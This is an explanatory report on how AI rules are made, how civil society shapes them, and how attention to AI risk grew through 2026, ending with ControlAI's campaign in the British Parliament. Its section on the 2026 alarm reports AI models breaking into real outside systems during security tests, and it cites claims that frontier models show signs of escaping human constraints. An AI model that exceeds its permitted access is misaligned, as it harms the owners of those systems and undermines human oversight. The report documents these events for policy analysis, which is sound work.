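# The growth of AI policy activity and the role of civil society in shaping it

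## How AI rules are made and where outsiders can contribute

AI policy is the body of laws, agency rules, codes and official commitments through which governments try to steer how companies and public bodies build and use artificial intelligence. Governments have produced far more of it since 2022, mostly through law-making procedures much older than the technology. Legislators and officials settle the final wording, but many of the ideas and some of the sentences come from companies, their trade associations and civil society. Civil society means nonprofit bodies outside government and business, such as rights groups, think tanks, safety organisations and campaigns.

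Nobody has a full count of this outside work. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 135 countries and assessed 615 civil society initiatives on AI, alongside 376 government frameworks. The true number must be higher, because its researchers could record at most one initiative of each type per topic area.

### The stages of a rule

A rule passes through roughly seven stages: someone gets the issue onto the agenda, someone writes a first draft, officials hold consultations, legislators or officials amend the draft, a vote or signature makes it law, agencies put it into practice, and eventually someone reopens it. Real cases skip some stages and return to others, and control of the text passes between different people along the way.

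At the agenda stage there is no text yet, and the outcome depends on which problems officials think they have. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), a US agency may start work on a rule because of new data, an accident, a petition from an interest group or a lawsuit. Outsiders can supply data, file petitions or sue. In legislatures, hearings do much to set the agenda. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and they used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for particular forms of regulation.

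The first draft matters because everyone afterwards tends to edit it rather than start again. In Congress and the US state legislatures, a legislator introduces the bill and staff draft it, and they are free to use an outsider's wording. In the EU, the European Commission, its executive body, writes the proposal. US agencies write their own proposed rules, though some first invite interested groups to negotiate a consensus and then base the proposal on it. Companies seek influence at this stage too. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products.

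Consultation is the most formal way for outsiders to contribute. A US agency publishes its proposed rule and usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment in writing. The agency decides what the final rule says, but it must base that decision on the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on the number of comments for and against. It must also respond to the major criticisms when it publishes the final rule. Comments are therefore most useful when they give the agency something it did not already have, such as a new dataset or a cheaper way to reach the same goal. Agencies can also issue a request for information, which invites comments before they propose a rule.

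Committees take over the drafting at the amendment stage. A US committee works through a bill at a markup, a session for debating and voting on changes. In the European Parliament, the lead committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's report on the proposal (European Parliament, *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*). The Council, which represents the national governments, works out its own position. Parliament and the Council must then agree on an identical text, which they mostly do in trilogues, closed negotiations that include the Commission. Del Monte (2025) counts 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024 in *Understanding trilogue*. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise so far.

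Outsiders can offer wording to a rapporteur or a friendly government, but to do so they need to know what compromise text is in the fourth column of the negotiating document that week, and they often do not. Waiting for the final vote is usually a mistake, because any amendment Parliament adopts then reopens the deal with the Council, so most trilogue texts pass without substantial change.

Small differences in a bill's wording can change when a company has to act. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, which compares similar chatbot bills across US states, gives clauses on children as an example. Hawaii's bill applied its disclosure duties when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, while Arizona's covered only "an account holder who is a minor". Some safety advocates objected that a company could suspect a user was a child, particularly one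 without an account, and still avoid the duties.

There is little room to change a bill's text at the adoption stage, when legislators vote and, in the US, a president or governor signs or vetoes it. Outsiders mostly supply pressure at this stage, or political cover for legislators who were going to vote their way anyway.

Implementation gets less attention than it deserves. Agencies write guidance, inspectors decide what to check, and courts settle what the law means. Outsiders can contribute technical standards and evidence of breaches, and they can file lawsuits. An agency can later amend or repeal a rule in light of experience, and a petition from the public can start that review. Legislatures can also reopen statutes, as the EU did with its AI Act in 2026, so a group that won a clause may have to defend it later.

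### What binds and what does not

"Regulation" means different things in the US and the EU. In the US, Congress passes statutes and agencies write rules to carry them out. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that Americans use "rule" and "regulation" interchangeably for a binding requirement from an agency. In the EU, a regulation, such as the AI Act, is itself a law that applies throughout the Union. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about* distinguishes it from a directive, which sets a binding goal but leaves each country to write its own law to reach it, and from a recommendation, which is not binding.

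A company breaks no law by ignoring a voluntary code, but a statute can give a code legal weight. Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can follow an official code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties, which gives companies a reason to care about the code's wording. International declarations have less legal force. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI carries no penalty for governments that disregard it. Such declarations can still matter, partly because other people borrow from them. Adeleke and colleagues, for example, based their index largely on the UNESCO recommendation's principles.

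Governments also steer AI without writing rules, through investment, procurement and informal influence. The Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy in technology, lists these alongside hard and soft governance in its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*.

### What outsiders produce

Research reports mostly help set the agenda. The Global Index, for example, is meant to let governments and campaigners compare countries. Model bills aim to shape the first draft of a law. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, from the US privacy nonprofit EPIC, offers lawmakers a framework that treats chatbots as products and makes their makers answer for harm, as they would for a faulty airbag. More than 70 organisations endorsed it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*. Comments respond to an official call for input. Tran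 and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments from 40 US federal dockets on AI, which are public files that each hold a call and its replies.

Outsiders can also contribute expertise through fellowships. The Horizon Fellowship, for instance, places AI specialists in the US government, where they work alongside the officials who draft the rules.

Campaigns try to change the political consequences legislators face for a vote. In June 2026, more than 130 groups signed a letter urging congressional leaders to reject a bill that would override state AI laws (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). Lawsuits can win money or changes in conduct before any legislature acts. Tech Policy Press' *States step in where Congress stalls on AI safeguards for kids* recounts the case of a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after forming a relationship with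 a Character.ai chatbot. His family said the chatbot had encouraged him, and the company agreed to settle.

Election spending influences policy at an even earlier stage, by affecting who becomes a legislator. In the US, committees called super PACs may spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Axios reported in *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) that super PACs were spending record sums to defeat state candidates who favoured tougher AI rules.

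### A divided civil society

These projects do not all seek the same outcome. In the summer of 2026, several kinds of groups were divided over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. The White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn were working on a deal to preempt some state AI laws in return for White House support for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. Axios reported in *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) that child-safety groups were uneasy about giving up state laws, even in return for this package. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had already said in Axios' *AI+ Government* that to pass something "mediocre or weak, and then preempt the states is a nonstarter".

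A free-market think tank disliked the same trade for nearly the opposite reason. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, Loesel (2026) supported relief from state AI rules but objected that the child-safety half of the deal would limit free expression online.

Groups worried about catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm from the most capable systems, look at whether such bills address that risk. When two House members released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, an AI safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Civil rights organisations tend to focus first on people whom AI systems already harm. During an earlier fight over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that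 a person wrongly denied health care by an automated system would have no redress. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* reproduces the statement.

Broad demands hide these differences. Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader both supported an open letter calling for sweeping AI safeguards, as Axios noted in *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Such agreement is real, but it probably would not last through a committee markup, where legislators have to decide which safeguards to require, what they should guard against, and at whose expense.

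### Tracing influence on a text

The easiest evidence of outside influence to use is an official record of who proposed a law's wording. California's records name the outside organisations that sponsor a bill. Most places have nothing so direct. The European Parliament, for example, publishes its negotiators' names and mandates, but these don't show who supplied the negotiators with wording.

Researchers can also compare successive drafts with the submissions to find borrowed wording, and software helps when there are many documents. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, matched lobby groups' position papers to members' speeches by similarity of meaning. They had no list of true links to test against, so they used retweets and declared meetings as stand-ins. Their best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is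 perfect. That is respectable, but a link between a speech and a position paper may only mean that the member and the group agree. Shared wording can have innocent explanations too. Democratic state lawmakers, for example, swap and adjust AI bill language in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", so a phrase can reach a second state without any outside group's involvement.

Released documents can fill in the dates. In *De Capitani v European Parliament*, a 2018 judgment on trilogue papers, an EU court held that the institutions may refuse access to documents from ongoing negotiations only case by case and with good reason. But Del Monte reports that a later inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, concluded that the Council and Commission still applied the exceptions to public access too broadly.

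That leaves insider accounts, which are often the only source for what happened in private meetings but are also the least reliable. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, notes that lobby groups may exaggerate their influence to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, nonprofits complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of nonprofits.

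Dür compares three ways of judging influence from such evidence. Process-tracing traces the steps from what a group wanted, to whom it met, to what changed. Evidence for some step is usually missing, so a strict researcher may wrongly conclude that the group had no effect. Reputation surveys ask participants or experts who is influential, so they measure perceptions. Preference attainment measures how close the outcome is to what each group asked for, without examining the process. It can detect the influence of secret lobbying, but it also credits groups with outcomes they didn't affect. Dür expects process-tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it, and recommends combining methods.

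A law can closely match what a group asked for even if the group had no influence on it. Suppose a state bill gives AI developers 30 days to report a serious incident, a nonprofit asks for 10 days, and the final law requires 10. The nonprofit announces a victory. But the committee's lawyer had copied the 10-day limit from a neighbouring state's new law so that companies wouldn't face two different deadlines, and would have done so without the nonprofit's request.

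Let p be the number of days the group wants, x the number in the final law, and c the number the law would have contained without the group. Preference attainment measures the distance between the law and what the group wants, |x − p|. Influence measures how much closer the group moved the law to what it wants, |c − p| − |x − p|. In this example p, x and c are all 10, so the group got exactly what it wanted but its influence was zero.

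In a second version of the story, there is no neighbouring law, and a trade association has the votes to extend the deadline to 90 days until the nonprofit changes two committee members' minds. The deadline stays at 30 days. The nonprofit missed its target by 20 days and appears to have lost, but a 90-day deadline would have missed it by 80, so its influence was 80 − 20 = 60 days. Dür discusses this as counteractive lobbying. In both versions, nobody can observe c. A dated draft that changed just after the submission arrived would help, as would an email from the committee's lawyer, but the researcher still has to estimate what would have happened without the nonprofit's involvement.

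Scoring groups against each other does not remove the problem. One method that Dür describes compares every pair of actors and gives a point to whichever one's position was closer to the outcome. This requires 190 comparisons for 20 groups, and it penalises anyone with an extreme position. Applied to the 1992 climate convention, the method rated the United States as substantially less influential than the EU or Japan.

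In April 2026, parents who said chatbots had harmed their children wrote to Senate committee leaders just before the markup of the GUARD Act, a bill to protect minors from chatbots, as Axios reported in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). The Judiciary Committee then advanced the bill unanimously. A bill with unanimous support at markup very likely had most of that support before the letter arrived, so if the families made the difference, they probably did so earlier, by getting the issue onto the agenda.

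### Regulatory capture

Claims about industry influence face the same difficulty. These claims usually allege regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers rules or their enforcement to its own benefit and away from the public interest. Some definitions are wider. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, includes other special interest groups, so a well-funded nonprofit could in principle capture a regulator too.

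Firms can capture their regulators without bribery. The economist George Stigler treated capture as a predictable outcome, since large firms care intensely about particular rules while voters' interests are diffuse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the ordinary channels as superior expertise, staff who move between regulators and firms, and power over the agenda. AI looks especially exposed, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

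Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show both that the industry caused the text and that the public lost by it. Tran and colleagues cite the scholar Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule that matches one group's preferences is not enough to establish capture. A company can ask for a sensible rule and get it because it is sensible. An exemption for the company's own products, of the kind McQue reported, is more suspicious because the company clearly gains, but the accuser still has to show that lawmakers would not have written it unprompted.

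## How government attention to AI risk has grown

Governments would have written some recent AI rules without prompting, so to judge what outsiders achieved, readers need to know how fast rule-making grew overall, and why. The usual source of statistics on this growth is the AI Index, published yearly by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The counts below come from *Policy and Governance* (2026), the policy chapter of the latest edition.

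| Count | Earlier | Latest | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed in G20 countries | 0 in 2016 | 11 in 2025 | A national law that software, then staff, judge to be about AI |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 | Mainly, a law whose final text contains "artificial intelligence" |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 | 102 in 2025 | Each appearance at a hearing mainly about AI |
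| US federal AI regulations | 1 in 2016 | 58 in 2025 | An official document that a search for "artificial intelligence" finds |

### What the counts include

The growth in state laws has been uneven. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), reported 49 laws for 2023 and 131 for 2024. If the two editions are comparable, more than half of the rise since 2020 came in 2024, and growth slowed to about 15% in 2025. A few states also account for many of the laws. California passed 20 of the 150 laws in 2025 and has passed 62 since 2016, while Missouri and Rhode Island have passed none.

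According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the researchers found these laws by searching the websites of all 50 legislatures for "artificial intelligence" and counting a bill only if its final version contained the phrase. They then added laws without the phrase from a separate tracker, although the chapter describes the phrase as a requirement. A search like this can miss a law on "automated decision systems" and pick up one that mentions AI in passing. It probably also exaggerates the growth, because a legislator who wrote about "algorithms" in 2018 might well write about "artificial intelligence" today.

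Stanford HAI counts 25 AI laws passed in the United States since 2016, 17 in South Korea, 10 each in France and Japan, and 9 in Italy. It counts only one in China, even though Chinese regulators finalised mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025, presumably because the count covers laws rather than regulators' rules. The ranking lists only countries, so it omits the EU's AI Act. A large act with many AI provisions counts the same as a law on a single narrow use. For the G20 countries, an AI agent searches official websites in the local language, Google's Gemini model classifies what it finds, and Stanford HAI's staff check the results. This method is new this year, so the G20 figures can't be compared with those in older editions.

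The witness figures measure how interested Congress is in AI, but few federal AI bills pass, according to the 2025 edition. The data cover 425 appearances at 107 hearings, with repeat witnesses counted each time they testify. General AI governance accounted for 113 of those appearances and national security for 74.

The number of federal regulations is the easiest figure to misread, because it counts deregulatory actions too. Of the 58 regulations in 2025, 28 came from the Executive Office of the President, including an executive order directing agencies to withdraw earlier AI measures. The total also includes an export-control rule on advanced chips and AI models that the administration rescinded in May. The total was almost the same as in 2024, when there were 59 regulations, even though federal policy changed direction in 2025.

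### Who testifies

Industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13% in the 115th Congress (2017–18) to 37% in the 119th, which began in 2025. The share of academics fell from 26% to 15% and that of government officials from 35% to 10%, while the share of "other" witnesses rose from 26% to 38%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, which is true only if the "other" category is excluded.

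Academics' share of witnesses fell, but their number grew. Fifteen per cent of 102 witnesses is about 15 academics, three times the total number of witnesses in 2017. The early percentages are also based on very few people, so a handful of invitations could have changed them.

The 38% in the "other" category covers all witnesses from outside academia, industry and government. It includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, but the published shares do not separate them from the rest, so the figure cannot be read as civil society's share. A bereaved parent or an independent consultant would presumably count as "other". A trade association might too, if the researchers classified witnesses by legal form. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, describes the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents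 technology firms, as "not-for-profit". Even an exact count of nonprofits would combine groups that want AI rules with groups that oppose them. Committees also choose their own witnesses, so an invitation may only mean that the chair already agreed with the witness.

### AI policy is mostly not about catastrophic risk

Many of the laws in these totals have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Twenty-four states had passed laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) by 2024. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use. The totals also include Montana's Right to Compute Act, whose main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing.

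The pattern continued in 2026. Jones reports that nearly every state with a legislative session that year introduced AI bills, on subjects including chatbots, children's safety, watermarking and digital replicas of people. CCIA has a reason to emphasise the number of state bills because it wants a single national approach, but others report similar activity. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots. By contrast, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, covers just three states with laws to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable models: California, New York and Illinois.

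*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) directly measured attention to particular risks in 684 federal documents. Some of the documents were enacted and others only proposed, and all had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document on 24 kinds of risk, separating documents that never mention a risk from those that mention it briefly and those that set out specific measures against it.

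| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |

Nearly half of the documents mention the security of AI systems, but only about 6% mention the possibility of a system pursuing its own goals, and 1.5% set out measures against it. Some of the documents hardly concern AI. One is a flood-monitoring act that lists AI as a possible research priority, and another provides AI training for government purchasing staff.

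These numbers are rough. The team chose its model after comparing several with human experts on only six documents, and a bill that never became law counts as much as a statute. The scoring also counts only documents that address the risk itself, so it could miss a general duty to test models, even if that duty reduced the danger of a system pursuing its own goals. Still, the count of 38 documents would have to be far too low for that danger to have been a major theme of federal policy. However, the documents stop in January 2026, several months before the danger became a prominent subject in Congress.

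### Safety institutes and the American reversal

Governments first set up permanent public bodies to address severe AI risks in November 2023, when the UK and the US created AI safety institutes around the time of the first AI Safety Summit. These institutes test the most advanced models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, other governments pledged institutes of their own and agreed to form a network. AISI (2026), the UK's institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy, which also made pledges, are not on the list.

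Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In 2025 the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, attributed that change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new names suggest that some governments had come to see "safety" as an awkward word, but they don't prove that the work changed. The network met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside companies and civil society groups.

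US policy on AI changed substantially after President Trump took office in January 2025. He revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had created reporting requirements for advanced models and started work on watermarking, privacy, civil rights and the effects of AI on workers. In a second order, on 23 January, he made American dominance in AI the goal and told agencies to suspend or rescind measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with it. The following month, the US and the UK declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries supported at a summit in Paris.

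In December 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to whether states held back from conflicting legislation. The order left child safety and a few other subjects to the states. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

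The federal testing centre survived all this, and by the autumn of 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its independence was less secure. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outside researchers gain little from this government attention to AI risk if they can't read the centre's results.

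### The alarm of 2026

A series of break-ins and a warning from an AI researcher brought the risk of losing control of AI back to Congress in 2026. In July, a test by OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction.

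*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a quick reaction in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and announced plans for a subcommittee investigation. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a federal law requiring a "kill switch". Three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, and anonymous sources with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason. The sources may have preferred to credit a researcher's conscience rather than lobbying, but the timing fits their account.

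In the same week, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which it had shared in outline with a few technology companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the letter. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued that week to obtain the framework under freedom of information law.

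This interest continued after the midterm elections in November. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes plans by two Democrats and a Republican to launch a House caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI systems. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a joint committee modelled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

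China's economic planning agency also announced plans on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In the same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Concern about control therefore extended beyond American campaigners and Trump's opponents.

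### What the public thinks

Americans strongly support AI regulation in polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

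Support crosses party lines, though not evenly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed in late September agreed with its title, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities of both parties, and 12% wanted less.

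Most people do not want AI development to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people preferred slowing it down to stopping it. Similarly, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A campaign for tougher testing therefore starts with much broader support than a campaign for a halt.

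These answers, like the open letter that Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader both supported, don't specify what a law should require. "Guardrails" could mean an age check on a chatbot or a licence to train a frontier model. Neither party has a clear advantage. In Labow's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Why attention grew

Better technology is the most convincing explanation for the first surge. The number of witnesses testifying to Congress about AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, just after generative AI tools such as ChatGPT reached the public. State legislatures and federal agencies became more active on AI soon afterwards. Campaigners were also active in 2023, but they probably could not have produced a sevenfold increase in a year without a product that millions of people were trying.

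AI capabilities do not determine how governments respond to them. Models kept improving through 2025 while the White House withdrew rules, and the main change from 2024 was the president. This federal retreat may have encouraged states to legislate. Stanford HAI describes states as acting in the absence of a federal framework, which would explain why state legislation kept increasing after federal policy changed.

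Incidents explain the timing of the 2026 alarm better than anything else. Hawley named the Hugging Face attack in his letter, so the connection doesn't rest on dates alone. But the attack happened in July, and the burst of activity in Congress came in September, the week Coxon resigned. Legislators may have been slow to absorb the news, or they may have needed someone with inside knowledge to explain what it meant. If they needed that explanation, part of the incident's apparent effect was due to advocacy by one person with unusual credibility.

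Public opinion moved too little to account for the timing. Navigator Research found support for more regulation had risen only six points since December 2025. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite the break-ins and the resignation in between. Opinion probably matters more as a background condition. Legislators risk little by voting for AI safety, but voters still rank the economy and inflation higher, so public opinion does not force anyone to hold that vote.

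The effect of organised advocacy is the hardest to measure, because the AI Index's counts don't show why legislators acted. It is easier to find in the content of proposals than in their number. The kill switch Lieu called for in September 2026 was already in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A legislator who wants to respond to a crisis within days has little time to invent a policy, so people with one ready have an advantage.

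Companies can prepare in the same way. On 9 September, as senators negotiated their bill, OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation" and offering to work with them on it. A few weeks after the midterms, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who was leaving Congress, complained that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them.

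## Open letters and ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

Campaigners who want a law that nobody has drafted yet first have to persuade politicians that the problem deserves their time. People worried about advanced AI have often tried to do this by collecting signatures. Governments have answered some of these appeals politely but have rarely done what the signatories asked.

### Four public statements

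The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the first of these statements in March 2023. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 30,000 others signed it, asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act gave the clearest official response. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its core message, and called for a world summit on AI.

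In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, asked for much less, in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Because the statement proposed no policy, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it alongside Bengio and his fellow researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the issue "very carefully", and about a week later he announced the first AI Safety Summit. The statement probably wasn't what convinced him, since he had discussed existential threats with the same three company heads six days before it came out.

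In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and more than 100,000 others signed. No government adopted the ban, but in September 2026 a Labour MP proposed one in Britain and Bernie Sanders proposed one in the US Senate (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The statement may have been the source of the demand for a ban, but it does not explain why both proposals came almost a year later, in the same month that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

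The most recent statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted over 1,000 names within a week. The statement targeted a company's reputation rather than a law, and no government action can be traced to it so far. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the same organisation's one-sentence statement in 2023.

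### How ControlAI recruited parliamentarians

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, sought signatures from legislators instead of scientists and celebrities. Its backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic.

The fullest account of the campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. It is a friendly account by two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The writers disclose these ties, and also that they took their figures on the campaign from ControlAI and let it comment on their draft.

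In December 2024, about three full-time advisers with no parliamentary contacts began sending MPs and peers unsolicited meeting requests. At each meeting, an adviser argued that AI could cause human extinction, then asked the politician to sign a statement. Afterwards the advisers encouraged signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament, for example by backing an amendment.

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first repeats the core of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence and attributes it to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads. The 2023 statement thus at least gave later campaigners something to cite. The second paragraph contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent systems that "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on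 the most powerful AI systems". Politicians who sign the statement are not endorsing a ban, a regulator or any particular test.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sit in the devolved legislatures. lgonza puts the total at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but seems to have divided all 125 by the membership of Westminster alone. The 93 at Westminster are between 6% and 7% of its roughly 1,400 members.

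Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met an adviser, 48.5% signed. That is a high rate for a frightening and unfamiliar claim, although politicians who agree to meet are presumably more open to the claim than those who ignore the emailed invitation. Emails from constituents achieved far less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

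### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The House of Lords then debated superintelligence twice. In the debate on 29 January 2026, the minister replied that AI would be "a driver of national renewal" and that Britain would be safest if it was competitive (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In May, an MP asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach to AI companies, and the minister offered only "ongoing conversations on further policy" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

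PauseAI UK (2026), which wants a halt to frontier AI development, also campaigned in Parliament. It told a parliamentary committee that it had helped to organise a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 and had coordinated a letter from over 60 politicians about AI companies' safety commitments.

The best evidence of ControlAI's influence is an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled in March 2026 by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter. ControlAI confirms that it advised on the text. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven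 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. lgonza calls this the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but that overstates what had happened, because the Commons had not yet debated the amendment when the assessment appeared.

Sobel went further on 8 September with the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. Three days later ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according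 to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but the government declined to back the bill, and Ten Minute Rule bills seldom become law without government support.

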